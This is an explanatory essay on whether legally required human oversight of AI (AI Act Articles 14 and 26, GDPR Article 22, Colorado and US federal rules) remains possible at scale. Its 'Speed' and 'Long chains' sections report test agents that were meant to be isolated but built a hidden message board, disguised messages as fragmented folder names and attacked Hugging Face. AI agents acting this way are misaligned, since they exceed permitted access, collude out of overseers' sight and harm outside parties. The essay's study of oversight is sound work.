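# What can replace human oversight of AI when the checks the law requires can no longer be done

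## What does the law ask a human overseer to do?

Many laws require that a person be able to check, correct or stop an AI system while it runs. This requirement depends on someone being able to do the checking, which is less certain when a system makes very many decisions, makes them very fast, or decides matters that few people can judge.

Human oversight is the legal term for having people monitor a running AI system, prepared and able to intervene, in order to reduce its risks. The practice is older than the law, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have worked on similar questions for decades in aviation, nuclear power, industrial production and autonomous weapons. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, made oversight a legal duty for certain AI systems. An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation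 (GDPR), has since 2018 restricted decisions about people in which no human takes part.

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law already subjects to outside assessment (Annex I of the Act). It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is on a list of uses in eight areas, including employment, policing, migration and the courts (Annex III). The list includes software that assesses whether somebody is eligible for an essential public benefit. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. A software company that sells an eligibility tool is a provider, and the benefits office that uses the tool is a deployer.

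### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* (consolidated text of July 2026) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them for as long as they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

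Paragraph 4 is the nearest thing in the Act to a job description. The system must reach the deployer in a form that enables the people assigned to oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to monitor it and to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces;
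- interpret its output correctly;
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

All five are abilities. The provider must make oversight possible, and the paragraph doesn't specify how many outputs the overseer must look at. Paragraph 5 is stricter, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where that law treats the double check as disproportionate.

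The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's operation and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the supervising authority, and suspend use. Within these limits, deployers may organise their staff as they like.

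Apart from the two-person rule for biometric identification, neither article sets a figure for how much checking is enough, such as a minimum time per case, a ratio of overseers to decisions, or a share of errors that an overseer has to catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) concludes that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective", and expects testing for it to be complex. New guidelines and standards may close some of this gap. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, provides for Commission guidelines on how to apply both articles, and European standards bodies are writing technical standards for providers. When Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, reviewed those standards after May 2026, three had been published as drafts and most were still in preparation.

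The same amending regulation postponed the duties themselves. They now apply to the Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to systems in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. According to the recitals, the reason was that standards and national authorities were late. The Act covers systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. So a benefits office that installs an eligibility tool in 2026 and never redesigns it could run it for almost four years before Article 14 applies. A private bank with an equally unaltered credit-scoring system could stay outside the Act's high-risk duties for even longer.

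### Article 22 of the GDPR, and why a token review fails it

The GDPR, by contrast, applies now. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, summarises this as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as contractual necessity or the person's explicit consent. Where an exception applies, the person keeps safeguards, which the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists as the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

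A human can therefore intervene before the decision, so that it is no longer solely automated and the ban does not apply, or afterwards, when somebody complains about a decision that a machine lawfully made on its own. The ICO points out that in the second situation the law requires human intervention only case by case. An office with more decisions than staff then needs people only for the claimants who object.

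Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, so any organisation could escape it with an "approve" button if one employee's click counted as human involvement. The Article 29 Working Party, which advised on EU data protection before the GDPR took effect, rejected that reading in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes the central sentence, which says that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), says that the review must be more than a token gesture and that someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must carry it out. That person should also consider all the relevant data.

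Suppose a caseworker sees a claimant's name, a recommendation to refuse and a button marked "confirm". She has not considered the relevant data, because the screen does not show it. If her manager also forbids her to depart from the recommendation, she has no authority to change the outcome. The refusal is then legally a solely automated decision, even though she pressed the button, and the office can issue it only under one of the exceptions. Having a person act at a later stage does not necessarily avoid this problem. In the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

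How much review is enough remains unsettled. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* acknowledges that nobody has fully defined what makes intervention meaningful. The EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, calls oversight meaningful if it involves active participation that improves the quality of decisions, and effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. This test is more demanding than the older one, because the caseworker could have full authority and the complete file and still fail it if her reviews don't improve the decisions.

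Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to EU digital law, and AK Europa reads the proposed change to Article 22 as a move away from the general ban. By March 2026 a draft compromise among the member states appeared to have dropped that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

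Having a person sign off a system's output does not stop the system from being high-risk under the AI Act, whereas real human involvement takes a decision out of the GDPR's ban. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May 2026, explain that classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system, which a human in the process does not alter. The provider's duty to ensure oversight follows from that classification. The Act exempts some listed systems that only do a narrow procedural task, prepare an assessment or polish work that a human has already completed, so long as they do not profile people. The way humans take part can help to show that a system does only this, but a provider cannot make a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

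### In the loop and on the loop

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for the arrangements under both laws, which obscures the difference between two roles. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish these roles by cause and effect. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop if the system produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

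A caseworker is in the loop if claims pile up undecided when she goes home sick, and on the loop if the letters go out anyway. Baum and Laux find the same distinction in an older scale of automation levels. At one level the computer acts once a human approves, and at the next level up it gives the human a limited time to veto. This is only a small increase in machine authority on the scale, but Baum and Laux say the human's role has changed in kind, because the computer now acts if the human does nothing.

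Someone on the loop can act at different times. She can watch in real time and stop a particular decision. She can review the logs every week and have the system adjusted, which helps later claimants but not those whose letters have already gone out. Or she can set limits and permissions before the system acts and revise them with experience, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory. In their example of a self-driving car, one person holds several of these positions at once. The driver confirms each lane change (in the loop) and can override the route (on the loop). Emergency braking happens too fast for a human to correct, so the driver can only adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

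They use these terms to define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor operations and intervene if necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. By this definition, oversight does not require checking every decision. Overseeing a process means supervising it from outside and correcting it. Someone whose approval the process needs in order to finish is part of the process, and can give that approval without supervising anything. For example, a caseworker who must click "approve" on every claim, and does so without judgment, is in the loop but is not an overseer. A colleague who sees only some of the claims may be a real overseer if she knows the system's weaknesses and has the power to stop it.

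The text of Article 14 supports this conclusion. That support matters because the conclusion may simply follow from Baum and Laux's definition, and they say they are not trying to explicate the AI Act's own terms. The article lists things that overseers must be able to do, but it contains no general duty to review every decision. It specifically requires a check before any action based on remote biometric identification, a rule that would add much less if the article already demanded case-by-case approval everywhere. However, overseers must be able to override the system "in any particular situation", so the power to shut down the whole system is not enough. And because oversight measures must be commensurate with risk, some grave and infrequent decisions may each need review.

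Baum and Laux also think that a well-run on-the-loop arrangement under Article 14 may protect people better than the in-the-loop arrangement that the wording of Article 22 seems to demand. This is a fair comparison of the wording, but the difference is smaller in practice because regulators already interpret Article 22 in their guidance as requiring real review.

In many offices the person who approves decisions is also the only plausible overseer. Baum and Laux see a conflict between these roles, because working inside the process makes people familiar with it but reduces their critical distance. One remedy is to put an independent overseer at another level. Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of oversight. In a benefits office, these might be filled by a caseworker who corrects single outputs, an analyst who looks for patterns across thousands of them, and a compliance officer who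 enforces the legal requirements. Only the caseworker works on individual claims as they come in.

### Authority, comprehension and environment

Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden, organises the requirements of Article 14 around three markers of effective oversight, which are the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. She does this in a 2026 commentary chapter, which Leiden University's *Human in the loop* summarises.

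The three markers, authority, comprehension and environment, closely match the legal text. Authority matches the power to override or stop the system, and Article 26 uses the word itself. Comprehension means understanding the system's limits and what its output means, which is why the Act requires training. The Act addresses environment least directly, through its requirements for suitable interface tools and "support". Environment also includes the time available for each decision. Even if a caseworker understands the software perfectly and has every right to overrule it, oversight fails if the queue leaves her only a few seconds per claim.

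Fink is concerned about civil servants who are formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions but lack the understanding or time to influence them. She describes this as setting the human up for failure. She also warns against using the person in the loop as an excuse to relax other safeguards.

### What the overseer is for

Fink sorts the roles of a human overseer by whether they concern the output, the process or accountability. These roles can be divided further into five functions, which are worth separating because a replacement for the overseer may serve some and fail at others.

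| Function | In a benefits office, the overseer... | Where the law asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | notices that the software has misread a claimant's income | AI Act, Article 14(4)(a) to (c) |
| Stopping harm | reverses the refusal, or halts the system if refusals go wrong in bulk | AI Act, Articles 14(4)(d) and (e) and 26(5) |
| Giving reasons | explains why this claim failed | Indirectly: correct interpretation of output (AI Act, Article 14(4)(c)) and the right to contest (GDPR, Article 22) |
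| Respecting the person affected | hears the claimant's side and takes it into account | GDPR, Article 22 safeguards |
| Bearing responsibility | answers for the decision | AI Act, Article 26, which puts the duties on the deployer and not on the individual overseer |

The first two functions are about results. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harms become less likely and less severe, and by that measure it doesn't matter to the claimant who caught the mistake, or how. Hearing the claimant matters even when the software decides her claim correctly, because if she never gets to put her case to anyone, she has still gone without something that the GDPR's safeguards are meant to give her. Giving reasons matters partly for the result, because a clear explanation helps her find and contest a mistake, and partly because it is part of treating her as a person to whom the office owes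 an account.

Fink thinks people are not especially good at checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs and are much better suited to providing the "ear", her term for the procedural safeguards to which affected individuals are entitled. If she is right, Article 14 emphasizes the work people do less well. Most of its list concerns detecting and correcting bad output, and nothing in it requires the overseer to listen to the claimant.

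## When does human checking become impossible?

An office can fail to catch its software's mistakes because its staff check badly or because proper checking is impossible. A caseworker who approves a refusal without opening the file, despite having time to read it, needs better management. If nobody could read the files in the time available, better management won't help, and the office needs another kind of check.

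Suppose a benefits office uses software that makes 40,000 decisions a day, and 1% of them, or 400, are wrong. Its twenty reviewers each work seven hours a day and need six minutes to check a case properly, so together they check 1,400 cases, or 3.5% of the day's decisions. If they pick cases at random and never miss a mistake, they find about 14 of the 400. Checking every decision would take 4,000 hours of work a day, which would require 572 reviewers.

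Suppose the manager tells the twenty reviewers to sign off all 40,000 decisions anyway. Each reviewer has 12.6 seconds per case, but a check takes six minutes, so they click "approve" without reading. No training would let them do the check in the time they have, though an inspector who saw them might blame laziness or poor training.

The office can't check everything with twenty people, but it could in principle hire 552 more, so full checking is not strictly impossible. If it employed several hundred caseworkers before it bought the software, its real objection is that full checking would cancel the savings, which may be a good reason to look for a substitute.

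### Volume

The best measurements of output growing faster than people can review it come from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The data included 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are merged into the program. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

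The company roughly reached that point after ten months. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer about doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without any comment stayed at around half. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and silently approved about twice as many as before. We would expect this if people can carefully review only a fairly fixed number of changes and approve the rest with little scrutiny. But reviewers may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the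 counts don't show how much attention each change received.

It's less clear that any of this did harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix after an AI-written change than to open a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also warn that these measures miss many defects and incidents, and the review figures are company-wide trends from one firm that was unusually keen on AI.

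The study doesn't show that full human review had become impossible. The company could have slowed down or assigned more reviewers, but it chose to route changes around them. Some firms go further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction from the company StrongDM to its coding agents that forbids any human review of code. The same paper warns that growing volume can tire reviewers and lead to shallow or skipped reviews, so an office that overloads its reviewers may end up reviewing everything badly.

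### Speed

Adding reviewers doesn't help if a decision takes effect before anyone can read it. Emergency braking can't wait for a review, but a refusal letter can be held overnight and still serve its purpose, so how quickly the benefits office's decisions take effect depends mostly on when it chooses to send the letters.

AI agents, which pursue a goal through many actions of their own, fall somewhere in between. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test asked them to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software, which was impossible in many of the tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the incident for METR, a research nonprofit. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about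 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

The first message on the main board appeared on the evening of 8 July. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents posted about every six seconds on average. An overseer who reviewed the logs once a week, as some on-the-loop arrangements allow, could easily not have learned of the attack until it was over.

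Some of this activity was noticed at the time, however. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff investigated and decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the affected software after an outage, which wiped the board. The leaders of that response did not know the board existed, and by 8 July agents had set up a new one. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July, a day after another alert.

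So people had several weeks to stop this kind of behaviour, and some of the right information. The failure in May and June seems to have been poor review, in particular not passing on what one team had seen. Speed became a serious obstacle only once the July tests were running.

### Difficulty

The investigation afterwards ran into a different problem, the amount of material to read. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They also had the message board to read. If the benefits office's twenty reviewers spent six minutes on each of 70,000 messages, they would need 50 working days.

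Wijk and colleagues say a similar investigation without AI assistance would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and their work was hard to check because a message made little sense without a lot of context. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them, though they saw no specific case of it. Greenblatt expects future investigations to be even harder, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

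Even so, the investigators thought that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. People could understand this material, but not within six days, and oversight can't prevent much if it comes months late.

More time won't help if the reviewer knows less about the matter than the system does. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives a rough illustration using GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions. Human experts answer about 65% correctly, and by 2026 the leading model scored about 94%. An expert who replaced the model's answers with her own would make the results worse. To improve them, she would have to recognise the roughly 6% that are wrong, which is a different skill from answering the questions. Exam questions are also a poor guide to an office's work, where the relevant facts may be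 in a claimant's file or the claimant's own account of what happened.

Studies of people working with AI suggest that a reviewer can become less useful as the system improves. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred such studies. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in decision tasks. Combining them lowered performance when the AI was better than the people and raised it when it wasn't. Because the comparison is with the better of the two, these results don't mean that people did worse with AI than without it.

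For some decisions there is also no agreed right answer to check against. Whether a set of refusals is fair depends on the definition of fairness, and a system cannot satisfy all the common definitions at once. If a reviewer disagrees with the software, nobody may be able to show which decision is wrong.

In their 2025 article *Is Human Oversight to AI Systems Still Possible?*, Holzinger, Zatloukal and Müller argue, according to Wilson and colleagues, that modern AI systems need nuanced oversight mechanisms that are often underdeveloped or missing. This claim about what organisations have so far failed to build gives regulators good reason to distrust existing arrangements, but it doesn't show that no human arrangement could work.

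### Long chains of small actions

Human approval works best when there is a recognisable decision to approve. The agents on the message board mostly took steps that would have looked trivial one at a time. They left messages by creating folders in a software service that OpenAI had given them for installing packages, which needed only minimal permissions. They broke files into hundreds or thousands of pieces, so roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 messages took up about 1.2 million entries. Someone approving each action separately would have repeatedly seen an agent create a folder with an odd name.

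Some steps would have stood out, such as using another person's login credentials or running code on Hugging Face's servers. But the agents took those steps late, after they had shared much of what they needed.

A benefits office could meet the same problem on a small scale. Suppose its software handles each claim in twenty steps, and at the fourth it records a one-off payment as regular income. Every later step is correct, given that figure. The caseworker who approves the refusal at the end sees sound arithmetic and a plausible result. If the office instead has someone approve all twenty steps, the number of checks rises from 40,000 a day to 800,000. The office again has too many checks to handle, and each screen shows much less information.

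### Automation bias and loss of skill

Even if an office had all 572 reviewers, they might not stay alert. Under the invented figures, each reviewer sees 70 cases a day, of which fewer than one is wrong on average. If the software improved until only 0.1% of decisions were wrong, a reviewer would see a mistake about once every fourteen working days. Approving every case would then almost always be right, so reviewers would be tempted to do it by habit.

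Automation bias causes harm in this setting. The World Economic Forum article cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed problems that the automation had also missed, or followed its faulty prompts without cross-checking. Error rates reached around 55% in scenarios where the pilots had enough information to catch the mistake. This is bad review in the strict sense, because the pilots could have checked but did not.

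*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists many suspected causes of automation bias, including tiredness, poor training, interface design, workload and task complexity. Workload connects the two failures distinguished at the start of this section, because an office that gives people too many cases also makes them worse at the cases they do check.

Skill loss happens more slowly. The World Economic Forum article argues that people stay competent to oversee a system by doing the work themselves, but this is the work the system takes over. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and gradually loses the feel for what a contract leaves out. The mechanism is plausible, and reviewers who don't check would eventually lose the ability to do so. But the lawyer is hypothetical, and the pilot studies measured over-reliance by trained professionals,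 not a decline in their ability over time. The article also notes that Anthropic, whose data show heavy AI use in skilled office work, declines to predict widespread deskilling.

### How to test whether oversight works

An office that says checking is impossible has usually tried one arrangement and seen it fail. To find out whether a different arrangement would work, someone has to measure how well people check.

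*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a position paper by Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum, describes two ways to test compliance. In one, an auditor works through a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Checklists are easy to use, but they can fail to show whether the oversight works. The office that gives its reviewers 12.6 seconds per case could pass on all three items.

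The alternative is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the system accurately. Researchers can also compare arrangements, such as different ways of explaining the system's output, to see which helps overseers most. Experiments cost far more than checklists and need people trained in empirical research. The results may not apply to other offices, and an office may have to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by running experiments where a checklist gives no clear result.

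They also warn that without concrete standards almost any set-up could count as compliant, and that an organisation can defend any set-up in hindsight as the best possible. Similarly, an organisation that wants to be excused from human checking has an interest in finding the task impossible, so the failure of its own arrangement is weak evidence that it is. Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto argue in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) that the quality, timing and expertise of human input should be assessed empirically rather than assumed to be adequate.

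In the benefits office, a regulator could mix claims with known mistakes into the reviewers' normal work and vary the time they have. Several results are possible, and each would change the argument:

- If reviewers find just as many mistakes in three minutes as in six, checking everything takes 286 people instead of 572.
- If they find only half of the mistakes even with six minutes, then 572 reviewers would still miss 200 wrong decisions a day, and hiring is the wrong remedy.
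- If they find every mistake but also wrongly reverse 1% of the correct decisions, they fix 400 decisions a day and spoil 396.

The last result would be the strongest case for a substitute, because full human review would take 572 people and barely reduce mistakes. But the regulator could only learn this from a test that also counted the correct decisions reviewers overturned. Such a test needs cases with a known right answer, so it works better for detecting misread income than for judging fairness.

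### How far better tools, training and staffing can go

Defenders of human oversight can reply that organisations give up on it too early, since many causes of poor checking are within someone's control. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload and working conditions. The AI Act requires the provider to enable awareness of automation bias, but the provider can't control the deployer's workload, such as the length of a benefits office's queue.

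Some possible remedies for lapses of attention come from efforts to reduce bias in American courts, such as slowing decisions, simplifying the task, building reminders into the interface and keeping records that could reveal a pattern. Those efforts targeted racial and gender bias, so they may work less well for attention. Applying these remedies too forcefully can also make reviewers distrust correct output. To keep reviewers' skills from fading, the World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots do without the autopilot. He et al. advise companies to set targets for how much people review and how deeply, and to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review.

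These measures can shift the limit considerably, but how far depends on its cause. Suppose the benefits office doubles its staff to forty and buys a tool that halves the time per case without any loss of accuracy. Its reviewers can then check 5,600 decisions a day, which is four times as many as before but only 14% of the total. For forty people to check everything, the tool would have to cut the time per case from six minutes to about 25 seconds. For long chains of actions, reviewers need tools that reconstruct what happened and pick out the steps that mattered. Adding staff would not help, because they would see the same odd folder names. When a decision takes effect in a fraction of a second and cannot wait, a person cannot check it first, however many staff the office has.

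## What does the law require when the human check cannot be done?

When nobody can do a human check that the law requires, the law can excuse those responsible from the duty, accept another measure instead, or forbid the use of the system. If it excused the benefits office that makes 40,000 decisions a day, the office could carry on as before. If it accepted another measure, the office would have to build one. If it forbade the use of the system, the office would have to slow its software down or switch it off.

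### Is the duty excused?

The argument for an excuse rests on an old maxim, *lex non cogit ad impossibilia* (the law does not compel anyone to do the impossible). Punishing people for failing to do what they could not have done is unfair, and it is also pointless because the threat can't change their behaviour. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law* (1964), listed demanding the impossible as one of the ways a ruler can fail to make law at all.

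The maxim that the law doesn't require the impossible fits badly here because nobody made the office run the software. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, a provider may put a high-risk system on the market only if people can oversee it, but the article doesn't order anyone to check 40,000 decisions a day. A provider that can't meet the oversight condition can obey the law by not selling the system, and the office can obey by not using it.

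Courts in other fields are also unsympathetic to people who made their own duties impossible to perform. In English contract law, a party can't escape a contract that has become impossible to perform if that party caused the impossibility. The EU's Court of Justice lets a government that fails to recover unlawful state aid plead "absolute impossibility", but not practical difficulties. A court would probably reject an office's plea that it had a long queue and a small staff, though these rules don't settle how a court would read Article 14.

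The maxim is more persuasive when the operator can't just stop. Suppose a cyberattack locks the twenty reviewers out of their screens the day before payments are due. Through no fault of its own, the office must choose between unreviewed payments and no payments, and excusing it from review for a few days seems reasonable. An office that dismissed the caseworkers who used to do the work by hand may face the same choice every day, but its excuse seems weaker because it caused the problem itself.

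### Feasibility clauses and waivers

Legislators can also write an excuse into the rule itself. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 offered people an appeal against an adverse decision "via human review if technically feasible", according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*. The clause never applied to anyone because the state replaced the Act before it could take effect on 30 June 2026, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It will cover decisions made from 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

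The replacement lets people request "meaningful human review" after an adverse outcome, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable", according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and have access to information about the system's inputs, limitations and principal factors. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. These requirements are much more specific about what a review involves than anything in Article 14.

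The two qualifiers excuse different things. Suppose 8,000 of the benefits office's daily decisions are refusals, and one refused claimant in twenty asks for a review. The 400 daily requests would take 40 hours, which six of the twenty reviewers could cover. Human review is then technically feasible, and would remain so with more staff if every refused claimant asked. A person can reconsider almost any refusal by reading the file, so the 2024 wording would rarely have excused anyone.

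Whether review is commercially reasonable depends on its cost. The new law's demanding definition of review makes each review more expensive, which makes it easier to argue that review isn't commercially reasonable. The law also covers decisions about public benefits, and it's unclear what "commercially" would mean for an office that sells nothing.

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a claimant who gets no review still has the right to correct wrong data and to receive a plain-language description of the technology's role. But the law gives her no new right to sue, and until 2030 the state's attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a curable violation before taking it to court.

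US federal agencies have to do more to obtain an exemption. Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), set minimum practices for their "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Some of these practices have feasibility clauses, such as periodic human review "where feasible".

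An agency that wants to skip a practice altogether needs a waiver. Its chief AI officer must determine in writing, after a risk assessment of that specific system, that following the practice would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would be an "unacceptable impediment" to the agency's critical work. The officer can't delegate this responsibility, must report the waiver to Vought's office within 30 days and must certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary where the law permits. If it neither complies nor has a waiver, it must safely stop using the AI.

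An agency therefore has to stop unless a named official gives reasons for continuing, whereas in Colorado the company that receives a request makes the first judgment about what is reasonable. But the official who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants it. An agency can also make its software critical by letting go of the people who could do the work without it. Almost any rule that slows the software might then count as an unacceptable impediment. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant couldn't use it to challenge a bad waiver.

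M-25-21 also covers decisions that are too fast for people. In a footnote, Vought gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm, where requiring human approval would not be practicable. The agency must still work out the appropriate oversight and accountability for it, so the footnote is closer to replacing prior approval with another form of oversight than to waiving oversight.

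### Can something other than a person be the overseer?

Article 14 requires that "natural persons" (human beings, as opposed to companies and other legal bodies) be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to natural persons. An AI model that reviews another system's decisions therefore can't be the overseer under the Act, however accurate it is.

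The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14(4) doesn't remove the need for human overseers. It applies to the abilities that the design must give them, such as interpreting the output or stopping the system. It could justify simpler tools for a system that poses little risk, but it doesn't let software hold those abilities in a person's place.

Software may still do much of the work of supporting the human overseer. Recital 73 of the Act, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, envisages competent people and, "where appropriate", built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German technology association VDE, says that providers "must" build in such constraints. The recital's wording is weaker, and recitals explain a law's articles but do not themselves impose duties.

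The Act is less definite about when the person must act. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that it does not generally require anyone to intervene before a decision. On their reading, the timing depends on the risk management that the Act already requires of providers. The provider estimates the residual risk, meaning the risk left after the other safeguards. If this risk is acceptable without prior approval, a person may review the action afterwards. If it isn't, perhaps because nobody can undo the action, someone must be able to intervene while the system acts or approve the action beforehand. Their examples of irreversible actions include emails to outsiders, financial transactions and changes to a live database.

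The paper treats remote biometric identification as the exception and calls the duty of prior verification there "absolute". That is slightly too strong, because police, border and asylum authorities can be exempt.

On this reading, the benefits office could send approvals and review them later, because it can usually correct a wrong payment. Sending refusals before review is harder to justify. A claimant who can't pay her rent while she waits for a correction may lose her home, and a later payment would not reverse that. If the risk assessment concludes that a person must review every refusal before the letter goes out, the office must check 8,000 cases a day, which takes 800 hours, or 115 reviewers. That is about a fifth of the staff needed to check everything, but nearly six times what the office has.

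The office can't get around this by pointing out that it has only twenty reviewers. The test is whether the risk is acceptable without the check, and the difficulty of doing the check doesn't make the risk acceptable. A shortage of reviewers is a reason to hold letters back or let the software refuse fewer claims. The test has a practical weakness, because the provider that assesses the risk also wants to sell a system that needs few staff.

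Nannini and colleagues suggest that when an action needs a person's prior approval, the agent should suspend only the steps that depend on that approval. The benefits software could keep verifying the claimant's address while it waited for a caseworker to confirm an income figure. They also want the level of oversight to vary between actions of the same type, so that a credit score close to the cut-off would get more human attention than one far from it.

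They say that Article 14 requires such case-by-case adjustment for agents and that no existing infrastructure provides it. The first claim goes beyond the text, which requires only that the measures suit the system. A provider could therefore plausibly comply by setting rules for whole categories of action.

### The draft European standard

A technical standard could make these duties more specific. Once the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), pointed providers to the draft standard prEN 18229-1 on "Logging, Transparency and Human Oversight", which Nannini and colleagues also discuss.

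The standards bodies have since split it up. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18229-1*, lists part 1 as "Logging", with a public enquiry that began on 28 May 2026. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which the German standards body DIN released on 7 August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The German enquiry is due to end on 7 October 2026, so the text may still change.

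The new draft has a clause headed "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" and another headed "Overload and conflict". Its drafters evidently expect that people will sometimes be too slow or too few. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring, which is consistent with the view that a person need not always act before the system does. But the headings don't show whether a provider that finds real-time intervention infeasible may choose another measure or must redesign the system. A standard also can't override the Act, so if the final version let software replace the human overseer entirely, it would conflict with the Act's words "natural persons".

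### Automating the evidence of oversight

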